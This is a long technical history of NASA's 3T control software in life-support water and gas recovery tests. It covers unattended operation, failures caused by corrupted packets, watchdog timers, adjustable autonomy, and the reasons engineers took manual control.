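The resets became more frequent, and after a bad weekend the team took both units "off controls". People set the pumps and valves by hand, and no program corrected the settings when a level or pressure drifted. The team judged that a pump or valve was far less likely to fail than the control system.

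This was a reasonable choice while the computers kept resetting. Hardware failures later halted the full plant only once every two or three weeks, and two units would presumably fail less often than four. After the software team replaced the power supply, this choice probably became the riskier one. Even so, the water team waited two weeks before returning the units to automatic control, and it kept the night shifts until 3T detected a failed nitrifier pump, apparently about two weeks later.

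The control system detected a pump failure, which fixed manual settings could not have done. A pump running at a fixed setting can fail at night without anyone knowing. However, one detection is little evidence of how often a control system will itself fail.

Bonasso and colleagues conclude that automation must last longer than the hardware it controls. This standard was hard to meet because the team had to replace almost every computer in the control system during the project. Failed disks and memory were easy to find and repair. The power supply probably hurt the water team's confidence more, because it failed intermittently and affected the plant in the same way as a serious software fault.

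### From a 95 per cent goal to empty nights

3T had also run by itself in earlier life-support tests, but other equipment there needed people around the clock, so nobody had to decide whether to leave the software unattended. Early in the water project, the software team proposed a goal of 95 per cent unattended operation, mainly to get the water team thinking about the idea. That goal allowed 8.4 staffed hours a week, or about one shift, compared with 14 or 21 shifts in the earlier tests.

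When the full test began in January 2001, the manager of the water team allowed unattended operation in steps. For the first two weeks, the software team could monitor the plant remotely during the working week, but a member of the test team had to be there overnight and at weekends. At the end of the month, the manager allowed unattended operation at all hours, which continued until 15 April 2002.

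Freed and colleagues write that the life-support group took three months to reach this decision, not one. Bonasso and Kortenkamp co-wrote both accounts. The one-month account is probably more reliable because it is earlier and gives dates. The three months may refer to January to March 2001, when the engineers still wanted to be able to command every part of the plant themselves.

Remote monitoring saved little labour at first, because someone still had to stay with the plant at night. In *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, a draft of the later joint paper, Freed describes this as a common pattern in which the benefits of automation come in jumps, and partial automation can cost more than the original arrangement until people can leave. In the water test, the main saving came when night staffing ended.

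### How one bad packet stopped the plant

About once every six weeks, the sequencer received a corrupted data packet. Freed and colleagues trace these packets to the wider computer network at Johnson Space Center. The failure spread in five steps:

1. The bad data broke the sequencer, which stopped reading its messages.
2. The unread messages piled up in the message server, a program that carried all communication between the parts of 3T.
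3. After about an hour, the server crashed.
4. Every program connected to the server went down with it, including the data loggers and the skill managers.
5. The circuit boards that drove the pumps and valves kept the last settings they had received.

For most of that first hour, the plant would have looked healthy on the display screens because the skill managers were still broadcasting readings. The screens raised an alarm only if they lost their connection to a skill manager, and they received no information about whether the sequencer was running.

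The server was also a weakness in a design meant to isolate faults. All four skill managers depended on it, so one bad packet could bring them all down.

According to Bonasso and colleagues, the failures "inevitably" came after the 11 pm check and before the staff arrived some six hours later. That window is a quarter of the day. One fault every six weeks makes eight or nine in a year, and the chance of nine randomly timed faults all falling within the window is (1/4)⁹, or about 1 in 260,000. Something that happened on the network at night, such as a scheduled backup, may have caused the failures. Or there may also have been daytime faults that staff fixed so quickly that nobody remembered them. If the cause was a nightly job, the engineers might have been able to find and remove it.

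### Air in the resin beds and the membranes

Frozen settings do no harm if they happen to suit the plant for the next few hours. On two occasions they did not.

On one of these nights, the sequencer stopped while the evaporation unit's condensate pump was running. Nothing turned the pump off when the tank emptied, so it began pushing air into the ion exchange beds of the post-processing unit. The staff had to shut the unit down and repack the beds by hand.

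The other failure happened while 3T was adjusting the water level in the biological processor's gas-liquid separator. The feed pump was running more slowly than usual while the reverse osmosis pump kept drawing water out at its normal rate, so the separator ran dry. The reverse osmosis unit then drew in air and forced it into its membranes at high pressure, which ruined them.

In both cases the settings were correct when 3T chose them. Slowing the feed pump is the right response to a high water level, but only until the level has fallen. The sequencer was supposed to change the setting again soon, and such a command becomes dangerous if no further command follows it.

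Freed and colleagues explain the air in the resin beds differently, saying that a pump drained a gas-liquid separator. The condensate pump is the more likely source because it fed the post-processing unit directly, while water from the biological processor's separator had to pass through the reverse osmosis unit first.

The damage to the resin beds must have happened after December 2000, when the evaporation unit started. The team installed its remedy soon after restarting the test in March 2001. Someone was present at night for at least the first half of January, so both accidents probably happened in the first weeks after the night staff left.

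Even so, the night shifts did not return. The water team had reacted much more strongly in 2000, when it lost its microbes and did not know why. This time it knew the cause, and the software team had a remedy. Freed and colleagues believe that being able to modify the skills easily helped to build trust.

### A watchdog timer in each skill manager

The remedy was a watchdog timer, which works as follows:

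1. Each skill manager keeps track of the time since the sequencer last communicated with it.
2. If this time exceeds five minutes, the skill manager treats the sequencer as lost.
3. It puts its own unit into a safe state.
4. The biological processor's skill manager also broadcasts a warning to the display screens.

The safe state differed from unit to unit. The evaporation unit turned off its heaters and its condensate pump, which would have kept air out of the resin beds. The biological processor switched to its stand-alone configuration and turned off its feed and outflow pumps. The reverse osmosis unit also had to stop drawing water to protect the membranes, and its own timer presumably stopped the flow.

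The time limit had to be well under an hour because the server would have crashed and taken the skill managers down before a 90-minute timer ran out. With the five-minute limit, the server could still crash later if nobody restarted the sequencer, but by then the pumps were already at safe settings. The circuit boards then kept those settings, just as they had earlier kept the harmful ones.

The protection had to be below the sequencer because the sequencer could not respond to its own failure. At least some of the plant's automatic shutdowns were RAPs, which the sequencer ran, so they stopped working when it failed.

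Cognizant failure also did not help when the sequencer failed, because its signals travel upwards and are useful only if the higher tier is still running. The skill managers could tell that the sequencer had failed only by using a clock to detect that it had stopped sending messages.

The safe states also had to be simple, because a skill manager without the sequencer's procedures and memory could stop its equipment safely but could not continue the treatment.

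A watchdog timer protects against faults other than the one that prompted it. Freed and colleagues note that the timers also protected the plant when the sequencer's computer lost power. If the team had only programmed the sequencer to reject bad packets, the plant would have remained exposed to every other kind of sequencer failure.

However, the timers did not prevent the sequencer from failing. If bad packets continued to arrive every six weeks, they would have caused six or seven stoppages during the nine months of test points. Each stoppage could last up to six hours, so together they could account for up to 40 of the 84 hours of downtime in the published uptime figure.

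### No single safe setting

The three main kinds of control failure left the pumps in different states:

| Failure | Effect on the pumps | Main danger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control computers reset | Speeds drop to zero | Microbes lose their feed water | New power supply |
| Sequencer stops | Pumps keep their last speeds | Tanks run dry and air enters other units | Watchdog timers |
| Building loses power | Pumps stop | Microbes lose their feed water | Staff revive the microbes and restart the plant |

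Stopping the pumps protected the membranes and resin beds but put the microbes at risk, so no single rule was safe for the whole plant. Even the biological processor's safe state cut off fresh feed water.

By then the staff had learned to revive the microbes, so they worried less about them. They expected the longest gap to run from a power failure just after the 11 pm check until people arrived at 4 or 5 am, and they could revive the colonies after that. Freed and colleagues put the limit at six hours. A saved record of the plant's state made it quicker to restart after a power cut.

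The timers ran inside the skill managers, so they could not work if a skill manager failed first. A float switch wired directly to the condensate pump would have prevented the damage to the resin beds even in that case, but it would have been another part to maintain.

The software team later changed the design to handle component failures. *A Dynamically Reconfigurable Software Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support* (Bonasso and Martin, 2005) proposes a system that engineers could reconfigure after a failure while shutting down as little as possible. Two years later, the team rebuilt 3T for a water distillation unit that was to run in an 18-month test. *Distributed, Embedded Control for Life Support Development* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Kowing, 2007) describes how small controllers inside the equipment replaced the large racks. If one controller failed, its control code moved automatically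 to another.

This arrangement would have been useful in the spring of 2000, when one rack kept resetting. It protects less well against corrupted data, because a spare copy of the sequencer could read the same bad packet and fail in the same way.

### The engineer on duty

"Unattended" meant that nobody had to stay with the plant, though people still checked it several times a day. Bonasso and colleagues describe a roster of 3T engineers who checked it every six hours, including at weekends. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that one "prime engineer" took charge each week and made three or four checks a day. The two accounts agree if the laboratory staff's early arrival sometimes replaced the check due at about 5 am. Three or four checks a day would have added up to about 1,300 to 1,750 from February 2001 to mid-April 2002.

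The engineer on duty could connect from another computer over a NASA dial-up line and view the live readings on diagrams of each unit. If that computer lacked the display software, the engineer could still view the logged readings on a web page. The lead controls engineer had written notes to help the others judge whether the software was working. The prime engineer was on call to go to the laboratory when there was a problem with the network or the data.

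For security reasons, the team did not try sending commands remotely, although Bonasso and colleagues recall several times when restarting a unit from home would have been convenient. Anyone who found a stopped unit late at night had to travel to the laboratory or leave it until morning.

A check every six hours was too infrequent to protect the microbes by itself. If a fault is equally likely at any moment, it will go unnoticed for three hours on average. One fault in six will go unnoticed for more than five hours, the lower end of the microbes' limit. If the engineer then needs an hour to reach the laboratory and restart the pumps, one fault in three will last more than five hours. The checks were better suited to catching slow changes and to finding out that a watchdog timer had already stopped the plant.

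Schreckenghost and colleagues explain that people had to interrupt other work for these checks because the software did not notify them of important events. The team did set up e-mail notices for one event, the automatic cleaning of the nitrifier tubes. A similar notice that the sequencer had stopped would probably have been more valuable, but another program would have had to send it.

Unattended running also made the life-support engineers less familiar with the plant. Freed and colleagues report that the engineers still used the data logs for scientific analysis but rarely watched the equipment while it ran. When something went wrong, they needed considerable time to work out the plant's state before and after the problem. In response, the software team improved the displays so that an engineer could see how long the skills and the sequencer had been out of contact, and look up the time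 of the failure in an error log.

Towards the end of the test, the team also put the sequencer's record of its procedures on the web for two weeks. Staff in the laboratory regularly used this record to diagnose problems. No important problem occurred during that time, so the trial provided little evidence of how well the web version would work during one.

The roster consisted of engineers from the team that had built the software, so they could recognise an odd reading or a stalled procedure more easily than a new operator could. The long run is therefore good evidence that 3T could work with occasional supervision by its developers, but weaker evidence that a crew could supervise it the same way.

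### Whether long running shows reliability

Freed and colleagues use the water plant as a case study in how people come to trust control software. They begin by observing that mission managers rarely fly such software. NASA originally intended a program called the Remote Agent to control the Deep Space 1 probe for its whole mission, but the program had only partial control for two weeks, during a non-critical period. Freed and colleagues argue that the most effective source of trust may be a long history of use, preferably in different applications and with many separate users.

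A long run without trouble places only a loose limit on the rate of failure. Suppose failures occur at random with an average of *r* a year. The chance of getting through one year without any is

*P*(no failures) = *e*⁻ʳ

If failures occur at random, at an average rate of three a year, the chance of a year without any is 5 per cent. A year without failures therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above three a year. At three failures a year, a crew on Mars for 600 days would face about five on average.

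The same reasoning applies to the watchdog timers. If the bad packets kept coming, about nine more arrived after the team installed the timers, and Bonasso and colleagues report no further damage from them. If each fault had a probability *p* of causing damage, the chance of nine harmless faults in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁹, which is still 5 per cent when *p* is 0.28. The timers' simplicity is a better reason to trust them than this record, which is too short to rule out a timer that fails a quarter of the time.

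Some errors may not appear even in a long run because they depend on events happening in a rare order. Before Deep Space 1 flew, researchers examined part of the Remote Agent with *model checking*, which systematically works through the possible behaviours of a model of the software. According to Freed's draft, they found five timing errors that extensive conventional testing had missed. During the flight, an error of the same type in another part of the program caused a *deadlock*, in which processes wait for one another indefinitely.

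Freed and colleagues also describe a controlled experiment on the software of K9, an experimental rover. Model checking and two other analysis methods each outperformed ordinary testing in some way, especially at finding timing errors. These methods might not have uncovered the weakness in the water plant, which corrupted data triggered. The team could have looked for that weakness by sending damaged packets to the sequencer in its laboratory.

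Freed and colleagues' stronger argument for long tests is that they give people time to find and correct problems. They doubt that a shorter test would have led to most of the changes made to 3T, such as watchdog timers and better displays. By this argument, the faults in the water test were more valuable than the months without faults.

But every correction also changes the software. The weeks before the team installed the timers are evidence about an earlier version of 3T, and the team continued to revise its procedures afterwards. The water test also lacked the variety of users that Freed and colleagues recommend. They note that each of the earlier life-support tests had a different group of users, so no group built up lasting experience with 3T.

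The Houston staff could also recover from mistakes fairly easily, by repacking a resin bed, fitting new membranes or growing new microbes. Freed and colleagues make a similar point about airliners, whose control software has flaws that are found in service but rarely cause a disaster, because safety margins are large and pilots can take over. A spacecraft has smaller margins, so a fault that made the water team replace a set of membranes could be much more serious there.

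*Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) summarises an argument against advanced control that Boulanger and Jones made in 2003. They held that simple, low-level methods could control life support adequately, and that advanced control added complexity without clearly improving reliability. The network faults support their case, because a simple controller that stopped the condensate pump when its tank was empty would not have depended on a message server. However, simple controllers would have left people to do more of the coordination between units. Nobody ran the same plant with simple controllers for a similar period, so the water test cannot settle the question.

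Jones reports that in 2019 the space station's life-support equipment still had conventional controllers for its individual processes. NASA's 2004 specification for the station's water recovery system required it to detect, isolate and recover from faults automatically, but the agency dropped the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to meet. Jones attributes the slow progress largely to the lack of opportunities to build and improve such systems. About a billion cars are on the road after decades of competitive redesign, whereas the station has the only operational life-support system of its kind. Life-support software therefore has few places to build up the long and varied record that Freed and colleagues consider the best basis for trust.

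## Taking control from the software and giving it back

No matter how long 3T ran by itself, engineers still had to take over part of a plant, work on it and hand it back to the software while the rest kept running. Dorais and colleagues point out that many control systems offered only automatic or manual operation. Adjustable autonomy allows many levels in between.

### What "level of autonomy" can mean

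Dorais and colleagues give four meanings and illustrate them with an uncrewed rover:

| What "level" refers to | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the commands it carries out | "Go straight 10 metres" | "Find evidence of layering in a rock" |
| Number of subsystems under automatic control | Motion only | Motion and science instruments |
| When it overrides a person | Never | When a command would cause harm |
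| How long it runs automatically | A day | A year |

These levels can change separately. When engineers took the water plant's evaporation unit out of service to change its wick, fewer units ran automatically, but the others still accepted the same commands and could run just as long. An engineer who ordered the reverse osmosis unit to purge its brine, instead of turning each valve, gave the software a more complex command but no more equipment to control.

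Overriding differs from the rest because a higher level of it leaves the person with less power. The 1997 gas transfer software ran for weeks at a time but did not overwrite human commands while manual control was active. This suited engineers who wanted to try new ways of moving the gases, but a mistaken command would also stand until someone noticed it.

A single scale hides these differences. Kortenkamp and colleagues describe a five-step scale in their paper on traded control, in which a person and a robot take turns at one task. The lowest step is teleoperation, in which a person controls every movement, and the highest is teaming, in which people and robots pursue goals together. The steps mostly reflect the complexity of the commands, since each step corresponds to a person working with a different part of 3T. The scale has no obvious place for a common situation in a plant, where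 a person runs one unit by hand and the software runs the other three.

Kortenkamp and colleagues also describe a semi-autonomous setting, in which the software asks before every primitive action whether the person or the robot should do it. The person can answer for that action alone or end the questions by choosing "robot takes over". For a later robot arm, they stored a level of autonomy with each primitive RAP and made the semi-autonomous setting the default.

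That default would not have suited the water plant. The brine purge had five steps and the reverse osmosis unit completed five or six cycles a day, so the purges alone would have produced about 27 questions a day, many of them at night. In the life-support tests, 3T acted unless someone had told it not to. In *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures* (2008), Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues returned to the idea of automating written procedures gradually, with people choosing how much to hand over.

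### Designing for full autonomy first

In 1999 Peter Bonasso concluded from five years of applying 3T at Johnson that engineers should design the machine and its control software for full autonomy, then relax that requirement at each level, beginning with the highest. In 3T, a person would first take over from the planner by choosing the tasks, then from the sequencer by choosing the steps, and finally from the skills by commanding the equipment directly.

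The main advantage of designing for autonomy is that the system must be able to check its own work, and it can use the same checks to follow a person's work. For example, the position wires on the water plant's valves gave the same reading whether the software or a person had ordered the move. If the engineers had designed the plant for manual operation, they might have left out these wires and relied on someone looking at the valves. Automating the plant later would then have required new hardware as well as new code.

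The rule also fits the way the team installed the 1997 software. They started the tiers from the bottom up, and people did the work of any tier not yet running. This gives the same arrangements as removing tiers from the top. The water plant stayed at an intermediate stage for most of its test, with engineers doing the planner's work.

But Dorais and colleagues, who include Bonasso, argue that a control system that can ask a person for help is simpler to design than one that must handle every situation alone. They expect that much of the development time and computing power for a fully autonomous rover would go into handling situations it is unlikely to meet.

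This argument contradicts Bonasso's rule if "full autonomy" means handling everything that could happen, but not if it means that the software can carry out all routine operations and check the results, while a person handles the rest. The NASA team's systems fit the second reading better. Sensor calibration remained a manual job in both life-support tests. In the robot-arm project, only a person could remove a protective blanket from the work area, because the robot was not dexterous enough.

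Full autonomy also requires sensors that a manual plant could do without, and the project manager did not always want to pay for them. The pumps chosen, for example, had no speed feedback. Manual control through 3T worked only while the software was running. The 1997 engineers issued manual commands through the control software, and the water engineers turned individual valves by running primitive RAPs. A crashed sequencer could not carry out such commands, and during the computer resets of 2000 the water team had to bypass the control system altogether.

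### From one setpoint to a whole unit

Engineers could intervene in the two plants on very different scales:

| Intervention | Example | What the software kept doing |
|---|---|---|
| Change a setpoint or warning threshold | A gas concentration in the 1997 test | All of its control tasks, with the new value |
| Take a sensor offline | Calibration or repair | Controlling the plant without that reading |
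| Command one device | Turning a valve in the water plant | Checking that the valve had moved |
| Run one RAP | Purging the reverse osmosis brine | Carrying out and checking each step |
| Suspend one procedure | Holding back an automatic shutdown | Monitoring, and all other procedures |
| Suspend a subsystem | Stopping the automatic operation of one water unit | Monitoring, and running the other units |

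Either the software or a person could make the first two kinds of change, so an engineer who adjusted a gas setpoint in the airlock shortly before a waste burn might have found that the planner had replaced it with a different value. Schreckenghost adds that users could specify which instruments they preferred the software to use.

Taking a sensor offline is easy only when the software can check the same condition another way. Dorais and colleagues report that the gas transfer software adapted its control automatically when someone removed a sensor from the loop. In the water plant, removing the shared pressure sensor on the nitrifier tubes would have left the software with no direct way to check the tubes' pumps.

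The control software may reverse a manual command to a single device. For example, if an engineer stops the evaporation unit's condensate pump to look at a fitting while the condensate tank is full, the RAP that prevents overflow may start the pump again. According to Schreckenghost and colleagues, engineers suspended automatic control while giving manual commands to prevent such conflicts. An engineer could therefore have to suspend the procedure that managed a pump in order to turn it off safely.

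Running a whole RAP is often safer than operating the devices one at a time. An engineer who purges the brine by commanding the two valves separately has to remember to relieve the downstream pressure first. The purge RAP includes that step, so an engineer who runs it decides only when to purge.

Bonasso and colleagues gave the water engineers the screens that the programmers had used to test the code. The engineers could use them to command individual pumps, valves and relays, run procedures such as the purge, or start and stop a unit's automatic operation. This access mattered most while the team was building and testing the hardware and in the first three months of 2001. Reusing the screens saved the work of building new ones, but they were designed for people who knew the code.

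In 1997, an engineer could disable automatic control of either oxygen or carbon dioxide, change the gas flow by hand and then return to automatic control. There was much less time to do this with carbon dioxide, because the crop used it up much faster than it built up oxygen. If an engineer forgot to restore automatic control before lunch, the oxygen level would probably have changed little by the end of the break, but the wheat might already have been running short of carbon dioxide.

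Suspending only the procedures that could interfere with the job leaves the most protection in place, but the engineer has to know which procedures those are. Suspending the whole unit requires less knowledge of the software but leaves the engineer more to control.

### Why monitoring continued

When an engineer took manual control, 3T stopped issuing the affected commands but kept monitoring the plant. Schreckenghost explains that the gas transfer software ran its monitoring separately from its control, so switching to manual did not turn off the warnings. Monitoring also continued, according to Schreckenghost and colleagues, because the software had to identify what the engineer had changed before it could take over again.

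The separation of action skills from event skills made this fairly easy, because the sequencer could leave the action to a person and still wait for the event. A version of 3T had already done this with astronauts during two space shuttle flights, in November 1996 and February 1997. It ran on the ground and used telemetry to follow procedures with the shuttle's robot arm, without the crew's knowledge. Dorais and colleagues report that it kept track of the procedures even when data dropped out or the crew skipped some of them.

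Software that waits for an expected event can miss some mistakes, as Kortenkamp and colleagues show with a simulated space-station robot. A person was supposed to pick up a light with the robot's left arm but closed the right gripper by mistake and grabbed a fire extinguisher. The sequencer kept waiting for the left arm to grasp the light, which showed the person that something was wrong. The software detected what the right arm was holding only because the programmers had added a camera check of the other arms to the method for grasping by hand.

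The same problem could arise in the water plant. If an engineer meant to turn the selector valve but turned the process valve instead, a RAP waiting for the selector valve would time out. The process valve would still be in the wrong position, and the sequencer would not register this until another procedure checked the valve or a pressure monitor detected the effect. Checking was easier in the plant than on the robot, because reading a valve's position took almost no time, whereas looking around with a camera was slow.

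The software could not directly sense some manual changes. Late in the test, for example, the staff released pressure by opening hand-operated valves along the nitrifier tubes. The software could detect a change in pressure, but nothing in the published description suggests that it could tell whether a valve was open.

### No carbon dioxide while people were inside

The 1997 software did not inject carbon dioxide into the wheat chamber while people were working there. This was an *interlock*, a rule that blocks an action while a condition holds. It differed from ordinary manual control because no person took over the injection, and nobody was supposed to inject any gas until the people had left.

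The wheat did not need dangerous concentrations of carbon dioxide. Its low alert level was 1,000 parts per million, or 0.1 per cent, and the engineers had let the crew cabin reach 0.55 per cent in 1996. But a stuck valve or a faulty reading could have let in too much gas. If the chamber held 27 cubic metres of air, about 220 extra grams would have raised the concentration from 0.1 to 0.55 per cent. A pressurised bottle can hold many times that amount.

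The interlock probably did the wheat very little harm. In the earlier tests, one person breathed out an average of about 39 grams of carbon dioxide an hour, and the crop took up about 43. One person in the chamber would have almost replaced the missing supply, and two would have exceeded it, especially if they were working hard.

The interlock's effectiveness depended partly on how much equipment it covered. If it had blocked only 3T's commands, a low reading could still have triggered the local controller's backup injection while someone was harvesting. Schreckenghost describes the interlocks as suspending "all control", which suggests that they covered the local controller too, though the phrase could refer to 3T alone.

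The interlock also needed a reliable way to detect that someone was inside. If an engineer had to set it and forgot, the injection would have kept running. A switch on the door would have avoided that problem, but the switch could fail, or someone might leave the door open after coming out, which would keep the gas blocked. Blocking the gas for too long is the safer error, since the wheat could survive a shortage and a low reading would trigger a warning.

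### Twenty minutes to purge the tubes

About halfway through the water test, the staff had to start purging the nitrifier tubes by hand because microbes were clogging them. They raised the airflow in each tube to its maximum for several minutes, until the pressure fell to a normal level. The purge often lowered the pressure so far that 3T shut down the biological water processor. The shutdown procedure worked as its programmers intended, but they had assumed that low pressure meant a fault.

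The software team changed the procedure as follows:

1. Before starting, a staff member selected "Purge By Staff" on the plant's main display.
2. This put a flag in the sequencer's memory and started a 20-minute timer.
3. If the pressure fell too low, the shutdown RAP checked for the flag.
4. If the flag was present, the RAP issued its usual warning but took no action.
5. After 20 minutes, the timer removed the flag and the shutdown worked normally again.

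The team could have lowered the pressure limit for the shutdown instead, since engineers could change thresholds while the software ran. But someone would then have had to remember to restore it. With the timer, the plant could be without this protection for at most 20 minutes, even if someone forgot.

Twenty minutes may have been too short for some jobs. Purging all eight tubes, for example, would take 24 minutes at three minutes each. If the pressure was low when the flag expired, the software would shut down the processor while the staff were still working on it. That would be a nuisance, but they could restart it long before the microbes were harmed.

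Staff could select the flag again during a long purge to keep it from expiring, but the code would have to handle this correctly. If the second selection started a new timer without cancelling the first, the first would still remove the flag at its original time, and staff who believed they had another 20 minutes might have only two. Bonasso and colleagues do not describe how the software handled a repeated selection.

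A real fault during the purge would be more serious. If a tube split, the pressure would fall much as it did in a purge. The software would issue the same warning, and the staff would probably ignore it because they were expecting one. The plant therefore relied on someone seeing the water or noticing that the pressure stayed low after the airflow returned to normal. If the staff finished in five minutes and left without clearing the flag, nobody would be watching during the remaining 15 minutes.

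If the team changed only the low-pressure shutdown, the plant was still protected against high pressure and against a separator that was too full or too empty. A narrower flag, for one tube, might have let the software keep responding to low pressure in the other seven, since it later used separate pressure readings for the tubes when it automated the cleaning.

A restart during the purge could also leave the shutdown disabled, with nothing to enable it again, if the software saved the flag but lost the timer. Clearing the flag at every restart would prevent this, but it would occasionally cause an unwanted shutdown.

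### Bringing the software up to date

When a person returns control to the software, its record of the plant may be wrong. Kortenkamp and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets to secure a fastener that the robot expects to be tight. They think small side effects are more common, such as a tool left at a slightly different angle. In either case, the robot could make a dangerous move based on how things were before the person started work.

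Checking everything would be safest, but it can take a robot too long. In the simulated station, the robot checked only what the person's actions had likely affected. After a manual grasp, for example, it checked all its arms. On the later robot arm, the team first used periodic camera scans of the whole work area, then replaced them with a RAP that located an object when the robot needed it, if the last sighting was old or an operation had just failed.

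The water plant could check more often because its sensors were already reading the equipment. Each primitive RAP checked its device first, so if an engineer had closed a valve, the sequencer reopened it only if the next procedure needed it open. The engineer did not have to return every device to its earlier position before giving control back to the software.

This method can also undo a change that the engineer meant to keep. The software has a record of the position its procedure requires, but not of why someone changed it. An engineer who closes a valve because of a leak downstream has to keep the unit suspended or mark it as unavailable. Otherwise, the next procedure may reopen the valve.

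People also had to supply information that the sensors could not. The 1997 software prompted the test engineers for the results of laboratory analyses, and Schreckenghost reports that a user could change the contents of the sequencer's memory directly. Such a change could fix an error in the memory, but it could also add one. Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted the interface to show people the information the software was currently treating as true, so that they would know what to correct.

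### Restarting from a saved state

The same checks helped the water team restart the plant after a power cut or a hardware failure. At first, someone had to work out what each unit had been doing when it stopped. The team then wrote a RAP that saved the internal state of the whole plant every 30 seconds.

The valves and pumps alone could not show where to resume. Their positions might reveal that the reverse osmosis unit had been in its secondary phase, for instance, but not how long the phase had lasted. Suppose the unit had stopped 20 minutes into that phase. Bonasso and colleagues describe how the sequencer would restart it:

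1. Read the saved phase and the time spent in it.
2. Set the valves for the secondary phase, if they were not already in position.
3. Check that all the pumps needed for the phase were running.
4. Set the phase timer to 20 minutes.
5. Resume monitoring.

After a power cut, the valves stayed in their last positions but the pumps stopped, so the sequencer could skip most of the valve commands and restart the pumps. The saved time could be wrong by up to 30 seconds, about 0.2 per cent of a four-and-a-half-hour cycle. The five-minute data logs would have been much less precise.

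The saved state described the plant before it stopped, so it could be out of date if someone had since worked on the equipment. The device checks would catch a valve in the wrong position, but they might not reveal that a technician had drained the salty water from the loop and refilled it with fresh feed. The unit would then resume 20 minutes into the secondary phase with water that belonged at the start of the primary phase, and someone would have to correct the saved state or start a new cycle.

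### Who could start a transfer

Dorais and colleagues use a definition under which a person, another system or the autonomous system itself may adjust the level of autonomy. In practice, people started nearly all transfers of control. Only the human could change the level on the simulated station and in the shuttle-arm project. Kortenkamp and colleagues also wanted the planner to be able to decide when control should pass between robot and person, but this was still future work in 1997.

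The life-support software could prompt people for help without giving up control. In 1997 it sounded alarms and prompted people for laboratory results, and it could take a sensor offline by itself. Malin and Schreckenghost extended this slightly in a simulated air system in 2001. When a blower turned off unexpectedly, the sequencer turned it back on, but when a heat exchanger turned off unexpectedly, the sequencer prompted a person to turn it back on and returned to normal control once the fault had cleared. The simulation also let people issue manual commands through electronic procedures, which displayed the conditions before each step and the step's expected effects.

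In the water test, people could send commands only from inside the laboratory, so access to it served as a rough form of authorisation. Two people inside could still give conflicting commands, or one could restart a unit that another had stopped for repair. Team members kept one another informed by telephone and e-mail.

Schreckenghost and colleagues proposed software to check who was allowed to give a command, settle conflicts between users and suspend any automatic tasks that would interfere. By 2002 they had built a prototype that gave each person a software assistant. The prototype could notify people of events and track their tasks and locations, but the part that would authorise commands was still in early design.

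## Why engineers stepped in

The 3T team published its reasons for intervening as categories and examples, with a few rough counts. No event-by-event list is known for either test. Bonasso and colleagues offered the water test's data logs on request. The logs were recorded at five-minute intervals, so they would show the long stoppages but could miss a valve that an engineer closed and reopened two minutes later. They would also show that a pump had stopped, but not why.

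The team's aim in 1997 was *management by exception*, in which software handles routine control and people deal with the rest. *Human Interaction Challenges for Intelligent Environmental Control Software* (Thronesbery and Schreckenghost, 1998) describes this as a balance between automation, which spares people the tedium of watching sensor data and controlling each device, and flexibility, which lets them deal with anomalies and novel situations. Schreckenghost and colleagues went further the same year, writing that their software handled normal operation and expected anomalies, and that the crew "only intervenes in exceptional or novel situations".

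### Four reasons from the gas transfer

Schreckenghost lists four situations in which users had to intervene in 1997: uncontrollable events and novel operations, unavailable instruments, safety, and tactics that the user preferred. Schreckenghost gives no specific events or counts for these, but other accounts of the test include examples.

3T had no control over the loss of part of the wheat crop because it managed the gases, not the plants' nutrients. New operations were also likely because the crop, incinerator and machines had not been combined in this way before.

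An instrument could be unavailable because someone had removed it for calibration or repair. With a spare sensor, the software could have kept operating without an engineer. Kortenkamp and colleagues include redundant or alternative oxygen instruments among the tactics for managing oxygen. Some measurements had no adequate sensor at all. Dorais and colleagues explain that the sensors built into some life-support systems were not sensitive or reliable enough, so people had to take samples and adjust the control by hand.

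The clearest safety case was the block on injecting carbon dioxide while people worked in the wheat chamber.

Engineers could also step in because they preferred a different tactic, even when nothing had gone wrong. For example, an engineer might want to try another way of moving oxygen. Because some of these interventions would come from curiosity, a high number would not necessarily mean that the software had performed badly.

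These are all reasons to take over from control software that is working. They don't cover the times when people had to repair the software or the computers it ran on.

### The routine work that remained

In 2002 Schreckenghost and colleagues named four routine jobs that were hard to automate: calibrating sensors, reconnecting data links, moving data logs and tuning the control strategies. Biswas and colleagues later added changing filters to the list.

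Engineers calibrated the sensors by hand, and it was hard to tell when a sensor needed it because a controller can mask the error. Suppose an oxygen sensor drifts until it reads half a percentage point too high. The controller will lower the real concentration until the reading matches the setpoint, so the log will show a steady value at the setpoint while the air contains half a percentage point less oxygen than it should. Someone has to compare the sensor with a second instrument or a gas of known composition to discover the error.

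While 3T was in control, someone may have had to restore the incinerator's data links up to 18 times and move the logs about 32 times. Moving logs involves no commands to equipment, so it is not strictly an intervention, but it still took time. Better connections between the computers could probably have removed both jobs.

Engineers had to tune the system partly because nobody knew the best settings in advance. Schreckenghost and colleagues explain that these were the first long tests of biological air and water recovery. An established plant should need less tuning, though perhaps not much less, because the best interval between membrane cleanings, for example, could change every month.

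### Causes in both tests

Few of the published accounts record whether anyone expected a particular problem, so the entries under "Foreseen?" are inferences from how the engineers described the problem.

| Cause | Test | Example | Frequency | Foreseen? | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste burns | 1997 | Starting the incinerator's software | Every four days in parts of the test | Yes | Scheduled |
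| Planting and harvest | 1997 | Working in the wheat chamber | Every 16 to 24 days | Yes | Scheduled |
| Calibration | Both | Correcting a sensor that had drifted | Unpublished | Yes, but not the timing | Engineers |
| Worn-out supplies | Water | Replacing the evaporation unit's wick | About every 45 days | Yes | Engineers, from conductivity readings |
| Tuning | Both | Changing the interval between membrane cleanings | Up to monthly for the membranes | Partly | Engineers, from water quality |
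| Nutrient loss | 1997 | Planting extra wheat | Unpublished | No | Probably crop specialists |
| Clogged nitrifier tubes | Water | Raising the airflow by hand | Increasingly often | Apparently not at that rate | Staff; later 3T |
| Hardware failure | Water | Failed main feed pump in the reverse osmosis unit | About 25 halts | Only in general | Mostly unrecorded; 3T caught a failed nitrifier pump in 2000 |
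| Slow ageing | Water | Flow meters and a blower | Five kinds of device in twelve months | No | Engineers, from intermittent faults |
| Power loss | Both | Restarting pumps | Five or six times in the water test; at least once in 1997 | Partly | Staff |
| Corrupted network data | Water | Restarting the sequencer | About every six weeks | No | Staff; later the watchdog timers |
| Control computer failure | Both | Replacing a rack's power supply | Almost every computer in the water project | No | Staff |

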